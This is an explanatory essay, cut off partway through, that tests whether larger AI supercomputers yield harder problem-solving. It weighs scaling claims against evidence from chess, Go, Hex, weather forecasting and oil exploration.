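# Do bigger AI supercomputers solve harder problems?

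## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI supercomputer is a large cluster of specialised chips, connected by a fast network, that can train one model together. During training, the machine adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters, often billions of them) until the model's outputs fit the data or the task. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out work also takes chips. Engineers measure the computation in both stages in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, and its inference compute is the FLOP it uses for each answer or task.

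Since the early 2020s, companies have overtaken governments and universities as owners of the largest AI supercomputers. They keep building bigger ones, partly to meet demand from users and partly because they believe a model trained with more compute will solve harder problems, such as evaluating a chess position, forecasting a storm's track, predicting a protein's shape or finding a fault in a large program.

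### What its proponents have written

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that seventy years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the exponentially falling price of computation. In his account, building human expertise into a program helps for a while, but then a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes it. His examples are the deep search that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the same pattern in Go about twenty years later, the statistical methods that won an early speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, and the neural networks that replaced hand-designed edge detectors in computer vision.

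In his essay, Sutton credits two families of methods, search and learning, which can use almost any amount of computation. In speech recognition, on his account, computation became cheap and "a means was found to put it to good use". He therefore does not claim that more computation is enough by itself, since people also had to find a way to use it.

Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, had made a bolder case two years earlier as a researcher at OpenAI, in an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". The journalist Kevin Roose obtained the memo and has published the first ten of its more than 25 pages. Amodei had watched a speech-recognition system at Baidu, the Chinese search company, improve as he gave it more data, compute and training time. He concluded that creating intelligent behaviour "is mostly about providing a large, minimally structured mass of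 computational capacity" and then shaping it through training in a rich environment. He compared this to making snowflakes by setting up the right conditions and waiting, rather than assembling them with tweezers. In the analogy, compute is the raw material, the training target is the laws of physics, the number of parameters is the size of the chamber, the design of the network is the temperature and humidity, and the amount of experience is the waiting time. Only one of these five ingredients is compute itself, though a larger model and more experience both require more of it.

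Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the idea a formula in *Three Observations*, an essay of February 2025. A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", he wrote. In symbols:

I ≈ a · log₁₀(R) + b

Here R stands for resources and a for the gain in intelligence from each tenfold increase in them. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ units of resources brings the same gain as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, but requires ten times as many additional units. Altman's case for spending the money anyway rests on another observation in the same essay, that the economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. R includes data as well as training and inference compute, so it covers more than hardware. Altman gives no unit for intelligence, so the formula can be tested only by replacing intelligence with something measurable, such as a test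 score.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, runs the construction programme that follows from this reasoning. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity when its reported revenue was about $13 billion a year. "There's no bend in the scaling laws", Brockman told Goldman. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error or task performance to compute, model size or data. Brockman has also asked listeners to imagine an entire OpenAI data centre thinking about one great unsolved problem in mathematics, or a cure for one kind of cancer. This is a use of inference compute, in which the cluster runs an existing model for longer so that it can try more ideas.

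Brockman makes a different argument about training. In the 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Alex Kantrowitz asked him whether OpenAI still needed ever larger training runs. Brockman replied that every step in producing a model "multiplies" with the others. A better base model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes in the later stages, so work on those stages does not make training the base model obsolete.

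Altman and Brockman are hardly neutral witnesses, given what their company has promised to spend. That is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, and it also helps to be exact about what the evidence would have to support. Three claims of rising strength tend to run together:

1. The weak claim: systems trained with more compute tend to solve harder problems.
2. The middle claim: growth in compute is the main cause of the improvement.
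3. The strong claim: more hardware, with methods and data unchanged, is enough to solve harder problems in any domain.

A correlation is enough to support the weak claim. Testing the middle claim requires estimating how much of the improvement came from compute rather than other factors. The strong claim is the easiest to refute, since a single well-documented domain in which extra hardware stops helping would be enough. Sutton and Amodei both hold views close to the middle claim, and none of the four men defends the strong claim as worded. The strong claim is still worth testing, because a company that buys a cluster gets only hardware and has to find the methods and data elsewhere.

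"Harder" also needs a definition in each case. It can mean a stronger opponent, a smaller error, a longer task or a problem that nobody had solved before, and the same extra compute can appear to help a lot on one of these measures and not at all on another.

### The chain from cluster to solved problem

The argument for bigger machines has four steps, any of which can fail while the others hold. A larger cluster allows more training compute. More compute lowers the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Lower loss leads to higher scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems researchers use to compare systems. A system with higher scores solves practical problems that earlier systems could not.

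Simple arithmetic connects the cluster to the training compute:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that chips achieve in practice. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (about the speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024), has a combined peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it delivers 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, uses roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

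*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumed the 40% figure for utilisation in large training runs, but real machines vary. A weak network lowers utilisation by leaving chips waiting for one another, although a better network usually costs only 10–20% of the price of the whole machine. Software also matters. AMD's MI300X chip has a higher theoretical peak than the H100, but analysts cited in the paper judged it less useful for large-scale training. Even the peak depends on the number format, because a chip performs many more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Peak figures for two clusters may therefore not be comparable if they use different formats.

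The number of chips and the number of seconds are more uncertain, because the owner chooses both. A company that doubles its cluster can finish the example run above in 45 days instead of 90, with the same training compute. It can also use the new chips to serve paying users or run experiments. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI did not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that decisions about who gets the chips were becoming more painful. He added that OpenAI does not necessarily train the largest model it can. A very large model is expensive to run, and the company has to run it many times, first in later training and then for customers.

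Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest industrial machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that precede a run, and that this ratio stayed fairly stable. Performance of the leading company machines grew about threefold a year and typical run lengths grew 1.4-fold, which together match the 4.2-fold yearly growth in the largest runs' training compute that earlier research had found. Cluster size therefore tracks the trend in training compute reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to the compute used for any single model. It can also understate that compute, because developers reportedly spread some runs, including Google's Gemini 1.0, across several supercomputers.

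More training compute lowers loss only under certain conditions. A scaling law applies to a particular kind of network, kind of data and rule for choosing the model's size. If good data run short, or the developer picks a poor model size for the compute budget, extra compute lowers loss by less than the law predicts. In some fields, the link between training compute and loss hardly exists. The chess program of 1997 did little learning, as Sutton notes, and used its computation to search during the game, so a faster machine directly improved its play.

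Loss and benchmark scores can also diverge, because loss averages over everything a model predicts, while a benchmark tests only a small part of that. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to how well it did, can raise benchmark scores without changing the loss from pretraining, the first, broad stage of training. Brockman conceded in the same interview that the field had become good at "training models on tasks that could be measured", starting with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The quality of a poem is much harder to grade. Benchmarks also need gradable answers, so they draw heavily on the kinds of tasks where this training works best, and they probably overstate progress on other tasks.

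The last step, from scores to practical problems, has already caused trouble for OpenAI. Brockman said the company always had the best numbers in programming competitions, but its models had never been exposed to the messy code of a real company, and it fell behind a competitor on everyday software work. From about the middle of 2025, a team tried to close the gap by collecting training data and building practice environments that resembled real engineering, including its interruptions. Brockman did not present this work as a matter of adding more chips.

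He also said that a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time gave it to an OpenAI model and had a solution twelve hours later. This example concerns the outcome that matters, whether a hard problem gets solved, but we can learn little from one anecdote from the seller about how often this happens or what the hardware contributed.

### How fast the machines have grown

Pilz and colleagues gathered public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included only systems that were on a single campus and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They calculated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating. Performance in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware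 cost rose 1.9-fold a year and power demand 2.0-fold.

| Date | Leading machine | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
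| June 2030 | extrapolation | 2 × 10²² | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The 2030 row extrapolates the growth rates, a method Pilz and colleagues call simplistic. They considered the chips and the money attainable but doubted that enough power would be available, since nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no industrial facility came near it in 2025. The projection is also sensitive to the growth rate. Performance grew 57-fold in the five and three-quarter years between Summit and Colossus, or about twofold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold trend across the top ten. At twofold growth, the leading machine of 2030 would reach about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, well under half the figure in the table. The data cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and the cost estimates can be off by a factor of three.

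So far the largest sites have been above the trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and building permits, ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known site in late 2026. The site belongs to SpaceXAI, listed in the table as xAI. Its computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts and amounts to about 1.475 million H100-equivalents, a unit that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one H100. The ranking changes quickly. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked an Amazon site in New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI expects these power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time.

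Pilz and colleagues had extrapolated to only 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. But Epoch AI also found that the single-site record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the older trend.

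If Colossus 2 devoted every chip to one training run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the formula gives about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifteen times the worked example. If the run used a tenth of the site, in line with the historical gap, the total would be 4.6 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI lists three users for the site (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor), so the higher figure is only an upper limit. Inferring a record model from a record cluster therefore means guessing at a training total that could be off by a factor of ten.

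### Why a rising trend does not settle the matter

Over the same years, AI systems solved harder and harder problems. That fits the weak claim but supports the middle claim much less, because methods and data also improved.

Researchers account for differences in training methods with a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the methods use it. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute, its factor is 3, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old one. The measure is useful but somewhat imprecise, because the factor is an estimate and depends on the baseline year. It can also vary by task, since a method that saves two thirds of the compute in predicting text may save nothing in controlling a robot arm.

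A hypothetical example shows how a plain trend line can mislead. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. Suppose also that training compute grows fourfold a year while methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows twelvefold a year, and the score rises by about 10.8 points. An observer who plots scores against training compute alone would attribute the whole gain to the fourfold increase in compute and conclude that each tenfold increase is worth about 18 points instead of 10. A company that relied on this chart, bought four times the hardware and kept its old methods would gain 6 points when it had expected almost 11. The size of the error depends on how fast methods improve, but the chart overstates the effect of hardware whenever methods or data improve along with compute.

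Brockman's own descriptions show how hard it is to separate the effect of compute from that of other inputs. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's next base model, Spud, contained "maybe two years worth of research" and would solve "much harder problems" than existing models could. He also estimated that new releases around December 2025 raised the share of a person's tasks that AI could do from about 20% to about 80%. He attributed much of that leap to better base models, but said OpenAI was pushing on every other front too. If Spud beats its predecessor, that result alone won't show how much of the gain came from the bigger training run and how much from the two years of research.

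Falling prices suggest that much of AI's progress comes from sources other than hardware. Altman writes in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. Pilz and colleagues report that supercomputer performance grew 2.5-fold a year while cost grew 1.9-fold, so a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much peak performance each year. The rest of the price fall must come from smaller models, better methods, fuller use of the chips or thinner profit margins. The gap between 1.3-fold and tenfold is wide, even though the comparison is rough because peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how fast a chip serves users. Nvidia's H20 chip, for example, matches the H100 on some inference work with a seventh of the raw computing power, thanks to its fast memory.

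Cause and effect also run both ways. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which more capable systems attracted users and investment, and the investment paid for larger machines. Some of the correlation between compute and capability therefore exists because capability led to more compute. Defenders of the middle claim can fairly respond that researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use compute and may take up a large share of a modern cluster. If so, some of the gains attributed to better methods in the efficiency factor are due to hardware, and an accounting that treats the two as independent will understate hardware's contribution.

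A clean test changes either the compute or the method and holds everything else fixed, including the data, so that any improvement can be attributed to the one thing that changed. For the largest models, the control run would tie up a machine worth billions of dollars, so outsiders mostly rely on indirect evidence. A strong model from a team with little hardware is evidence against the middle claim, and a far larger run that brings a small gain is evidence against the strong claim. Board games allow a much cleaner test, because anyone can run the same program at two speeds and have the two versions play each other.

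## Chess and Go: playing strength per tenfold increase in computing power

Chess organisations measure playing strength with Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match between them. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap of zero gives an expected score of 50%. For the higher-rated player, a gap of 200 points gives about 76% and 400 points about 91%. The scale has no natural zero, so a rating only describes results against other rated players. Garry Kasparov was rated about 2850 when he lost to Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, in 1997. By 2021 the best programs were rated above 3500, but those ratings came from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ratings.

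A chess program chooses its move largely by looking ahead. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, and each allows about 35 replies, so looking two half-moves ahead means examining some 1,200 positions, three means 43,000 and four means 1.5 million. In Go, where a typical position offers roughly 250 legal moves, the number of positions grows much faster. Chess programs use a technique called alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that cannot affect the choice. At best, this reduces the growth per half-move from a factor of 35 to its square root, about 6. Even then, a computer ten times as fast can search only about 1.3 half-moves further (log 10 / log 6). If every extra half-move adds a similar number of rating points, each tenfold increase in compute should also add a similar number of points.

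### Five fields, one kind of curve

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found this pattern in the historical record. They studied chess, Go and three economically important fields: weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They compared performance in each field with the computing power used, whereas earlier economic work had mostly used spending on information technology as a stand-in for computing.

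Their model is a production function, the equation economists use to relate an output to its inputs. Economists usually assume a power law, Y = A·C^β, in which ten times the compute C multiplies the output Y by a fixed factor. The five fields fitted a different form better:

Y = α + β · log₁₀(C)

This formula has the same form as Sam Altman's formula for intelligence, so steady gains again require exponentially growing compute. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute, β, was 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Either gain would raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 80%.

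The team also used an analysis of variance to estimate the share of the variation in performance that compute explained. That share was 88% in chess and ranged from 49% to 94% across the fields studied. MIT News described the study as a working paper when it appeared.

Compute used in chess grew by a factor of about 1.38 (10^0.14) a year. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase, that growth would add about 34 points a year (0.14 × 242). Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, which leaves fewer than 4 points a year for everything else. The total growth of compute in chess is less clear, because the paper gives both a factor of 10⁸ and a factor of 140. At 1.38-fold a year, the first would take 57 years and the second 15, so the two cannot describe the same period at that rate.

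Whether chess strength follows a power law depends partly on the choice of scale. Elo is logarithmic, with a gap of 400 points meaning odds of ten to one. The 242 points gained from ten times the compute therefore multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about four. Measured in odds, chess strength does follow a power law, growing roughly as C^0.6, where C is compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same conversion for programs that learn to play by themselves. The growth in odds is less than proportional to compute, but it seems more favorable than the same improvement described as a linear gain in Elo from an exponential increase in compute.

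### How much of the chess gain came from hardware

Chess software also improved over the same decades. The slope of 242 points includes some of that improvement, so we cannot conclude from the calculation above that hardware supplied 34 of the 37.6 points.

Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing power caused the improvement in play. Searching more of the game tree is a plausible mechanism, and reverse causation is unlikely because chipmakers built faster processors for customers who mostly had no interest in chess. But the mechanism doesn't show how much hardware contributed, and software improved over the same period, so it may explain some of the gains.

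An appendix to the paper applies a stricter test, comparing changes in compute with changes in ratings from one observation to the next, which removes their shared upward trend. In chess, the slope falls from 242 to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, and changes in compute explain only 3% of the variation in rating changes. The Go result weakens less, with a slope of 209 points and 24% of the variation explained. The low chess figure is weak evidence against a hardware effect, because errors in dating or measuring compute distort small changes far more and push the slope towards zero. But it does show that most of the 88% came from compute and ratings both rising over time.

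With board games, researchers can avoid this problem by running an old program on a new machine, or the reverse. Thompson and colleagues cite one such experiment, Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on an AI research forum. Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, limited the number of positions it could search, and had it play thousands of games against slower copies of itself and older programs. He estimated that on a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop chip from 1994, it would have matched Kasparov's rating of 2850.

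Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips to reach that level three years later. Hsu (1999), one of its designers, wrote in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. He called speed "secondary" though still important, and thought a redesigned chip might beat the world champion from inside a desktop computer. He meant better special-purpose hardware, whereas Hippke's result concerns better software on an ordinary processor.

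Hippke inferred the program's speed on a 486 from benchmarks rather than running it on a real one, and he gave it a gigabyte of memory, which hardly any machine of that time had. In answer to a reader, he acknowledged that modern processors search about twice as many positions per unit of rated speed as a 1990s Pentium, so his conversion overstates the old chip's speed. Correcting for this would lower the program's rating somewhat and perhaps shift the date by a year or two. The program still would not need a supercomputer, because the fast hardware of 1997 made up for software that nobody had written yet.

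In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran the reverse experiment, playing Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, on a modern server against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. From that score he estimated its rating at 2689, compared with 2415 on a 1994 Pentium, a gain of 274 points from about 200 times the compute. The full gap between Rebel on the old chip and Stockfish on the new server was 1,215 points, so the faster hardware closed only 23% of it.

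Hardware accounted for more of the improvement over a shorter period. Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast in that time, and giving the old version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. That is half the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list, or 30% of the gap in the Stockfish team's own tests, which exaggerate differences because the program plays against itself. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13.

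These experiments can be put on the same footing as the historical slope by dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases behind it:

| Test | What changed | Approximate Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, historical chess ratings | Hardware and software | 242 |
| Thompson and colleagues, changes between observations | Hardware and software | 93 |
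| Stockfish 3, given 8 times the compute | Hardware only | 210 |
| Stockfish 8, from a 2019 processor down to a 486 | Hardware only | 170 |
| Rebel 6, given about 200 times the compute | Hardware only | 120 |

With the same software, a tenfold increase in computing power adds about 120 to 210 rating points. Computing power has historically grown by a factor of about 1.38 (10^0.14) a year, so it accounts for about 17 to 29 of the 37.6 points gained yearly, or roughly half to three quarters. These are rough figures from fast games, and Hippke found that the gain per tenfold increase shrinks as computing power rises.

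Even this range makes the split between hardware and software look clearer than it is, because the split depends on which changes first. If Rebel's hardware is upgraded first, the hardware accounts for 274 points and the new software for 941. Changing the software first gives a different result. Stockfish 8 on a 486 plays at about 2850, some 435 points above Rebel on a slightly faster Pentium, which leaves about 780 of the 1,215 points for modern hardware and later versions of Stockfish. The comparison mixes rating lists, but the difference between the two results is too large for that to explain. A better program gains more from each additional position it searches, so hardware and software multiply each other's value, much as Greg Brockman claimed for the stages of building a language model.

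Some of the improvement credited to software also depended on hardware. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that chess programmers have used large computers to compile tables of perfect endgame play and to tune their programs. Stockfish's developers also use a great deal of computing to test new versions against old ones. The chess record easily supports the weak claim, but it is compatible with the middle claim, that compute was the main cause, only under some ways of dividing the credit. To match Stockfish 13 in 2021, Rebel would have needed to search about 800 times as many positions, even with Stockfish limited to 20,000 per move.

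### AlphaGo and learned play

This kind of search worked poorly in Go because each position allows so many moves and because programmers found it hard to write rules for judging a position. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, used one neural network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It then explored the proposed moves using Monte Carlo tree search, concentrating on those that kept looking good. The networks learned first from games by human experts and then from games AlphaGo played against itself.

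Programs that learn to play use computing power both in training and during each game. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared successive versions of AlphaGo with five seconds of thinking time per move. GPUs are graphics processors, the usual chips for neural networks, and TPUs are Google's equivalent.

| Version | Best-known result | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
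|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, by January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master played on one-twelfth as many chips as AlphaGo Lee, yet its rating was more than 1,100 points higher. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the reduction in chips alone should have lowered its rating by about 265 points. Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. According to DeepMind's paper, Master already used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and architecture, together with human data. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Master's basic architecture as unchanged from earlier versions,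 but DeepMind was in a better position to know because it built the program.

To isolate the effect of the network's design, the same team trained four networks on one fixed set of self-play games and combined each with the same search. Switching to a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past some layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two separate networks into one added about another 600, partly because the merged network needed less computation. At the historical rate for Go, computing power would have to grow almost 80,000-fold to produce the combined gain of about 1,200 points, though this extrapolation should not be taken literally.

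Compute still mattered to AlphaGo Zero. When it played its network's most probable move without any search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Five seconds of search per move on four TPUs added 2,130 points. Training also used far more compute than the hardware used in play suggests. A first version trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The final version had a network with twice as many blocks of layers and trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

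AlphaZero applied the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5,000 TPUs generated practice games and 64 newer ones trained the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, which on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

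AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. These counts don't measure computing power, because a neural network does far more arithmetic per position than a handwritten formula. AlphaZero, running on four TPUs, used that arithmetic to judge fewer positions better, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero's rating also rose faster than Stockfish's when both had more time per move. The ranking reverses on weak hardware. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program built on AlphaZero's ideas, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s-class processor.

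AlphaZero is the best evidence from games for Rich Sutton's view of hardware. DeepMind's researchers still had to invent the method, but it would have been of little use without thousands of fast chips for training.

A developer can also use compute inefficiently by choosing the wrong network size. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago and worked out the best network size for each training budget. If the same relationship holds for Go and chess, which they could not confirm, DeepMind's networks were up to 100 times too small, and larger ones would have played better after the same amount of training. Smaller networks do have an advantage in timed games, because they can evaluate more positions per second.

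### Training against search in Hex

DeepMind's experiments were too expensive for most outsiders to repeat with many different amounts of computing power. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) ran such experiments with Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect opposite sides. Enlarging the board makes the game harder. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the network's width and depth and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots along the way. All the training took about 500 hours on a consumer graphics card.

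For each board, Jones took the best rating achieved at each level of training compute. The curves all have the same shape. At first, extra compute does not raise the rating, because the program still plays almost at random. The rating then climbs by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute and flattens when play becomes perfect. During the climb, a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the time. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

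The slope for Hex is twice the one for chess and Go, but Jones could choose the best network size for each amount of computing power, whereas the historical record contains whatever programs people happened to build. His curve also stops rising once a program plays Hex perfectly, so even in an ideal domain extra hardware helps only over a limited range.

Curves fitted to results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well, and the predictions became more accurate with each board added to the fit. This kind of regularity makes developers willing to commit to a large training run based on the results of small ones. However, Hex has very simple rules, and Jones wanted to see whether the smooth curves would appear in other games.

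Jones then varied how many positions each trained program could search before a move. Ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the search during play, until the program searched only a single position. Because training happens once and every game requires new search, a program that will play millions of games can reach a given strength with less total compute if it is trained more. For one important match, it may be better to train less and search more. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same gain in strength. He explains the near balance by the fact that search only has to solve the position on the board, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

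### Why games suit scaling

All these results depend on exact rules. A computer can work out exactly how any move changes the board, so even a search 20 moves deep contains no errors about which moves are legal or what the board would look like. The rules also determine who has won, so the program can grade every game accurately and automatically. Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that Go's rules suit neural networks especially well because a pattern of stones means much the same wherever it occurs on the board, while a chess pawn's options depend on its row.

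Because the rules of chess and Go are exact, a program can produce its own training data by playing against itself. More computing power lets it generate more games, whereas the supply of human games is limited. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human expert games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught version overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training.

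In Go and chess, a larger cluster supplies both the computation and the data, so the strong claim is closer to true than it would otherwise be. A program can practise forecasting storms or curing patients in the same way only if it has an accurate enough simulator of the weather or the patient.

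## Weather forecasting and oil exploration

Weather services have used computers to simulate the atmosphere since the 1950s, though far less exactly than the rules of chess simulate a game. In numerical weather prediction, the traditional way of forecasting by computer, a model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to work out how every cell will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast period.

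The model also needs a starting state. Observations from satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft leave gaps, which forecasters fill through data assimilation, combining new observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly because the atmosphere is chaotic. Forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting states, to see how far the outcome could vary. Running an ensemble can multiply the computing needed by 50 to 100.

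A finer grid captures mountains and storms better but takes much more computation. Halving the horizontal spacing quadruples the number of cells. It also requires time steps about half as long, because the calculation becomes unstable if a disturbance crosses more than about one cell per step. The computation therefore rises about eightfold, and *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* gives the same figure for each doubling of resolution. At that rate, ten times the compute shrinks the spacing by a factor of only 2.2, the cube root of ten. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs the leading global model, went from a spacing of 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by the eightfold rule took about 13,000 times as much computation. Reaching 1 kilometre, with more layers and variables, would take another 2,000-fold increase.

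### Forecast errors and dry wells

Thompson and colleagues compared the accuracy of temperature forecasts from NOAA, the US weather agency, with the speed of its supercomputers. The average error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a drop in error of about a third of a degree, and the gain was similar for forecasts up to seven days ahead.

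An improvement of a third of a degree is most of the difference in accuracy between one day's forecast and the next. On the fitted lines, with roughly the computing power of 2017, the error was about 0.4 °F larger for a four-day forecast than for a three-day one, and each further day added about 0.5 °F. Ten times the compute therefore gave between half a day and a day of extra warning.

NOAA's computing power grew by about half every year. At that pace, the slope predicts that forecast error would fall by 2.7 °F over the 45 years, nearly all of the observed 2.8 °F. The match is weak evidence that computing power caused the improvement, because the slope comes from the same trend and, as in chess, includes the effect of other improvements, here satellites and better data assimilation. The stricter test, which uses changes between observations, found a smaller gain for day three of 0.21 °F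 per tenfold increase in computing power, and Thompson and colleagues could not distinguish the results for days four to seven from zero. That test can miss real effects, since modellers may need years to adapt their software to a new supercomputer.

NOAA's own experiments are better evidence that more computing power makes forecasts more accurate. If a forecast normally has to be ready in one hour, engineers can let a more demanding version run for two hours and check whether it is more accurate. The observations stay the same, so any improvement comes from the extra computation and the method that uses it. NOAA uses such results to justify requests for new machines. Hardware clearly helped, but its share of the 2.8 °F is unknown because Thompson and colleagues describe these experiments without giving figures.

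Oil companies use supercomputers to turn the echoes of seismic waves into a picture of the rock underground. For BP's exploratory offshore wells, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the drilling success rate. Meanwhile, the easier sites ran out, and the success rate at a fixed level of compute fell by 14 points a year. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which at that rate would have added about 10 points a year, not enough to offset the decline.

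This linear relationship cannot hold for long. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, that would add about 230 points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. Comparing changes between observations halves the estimated gain to 22 points. Thompson and colleagues also write that the effect differed substantially between companies, perhaps because of geology, but they report a result only for BP. They dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its recorded success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%.

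### Forecasts learned from past weather

A physical model becomes more accurate on a faster computer, but decades of stored weather records improve it only if experts use them to refine its equations. A learned model trains on the records directly. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's GraphCast. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 is a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather, that ECMWF made by running a single modern physical model, with data assimilation, over the old observations. It gives a complete map of the atmosphere for every hour.

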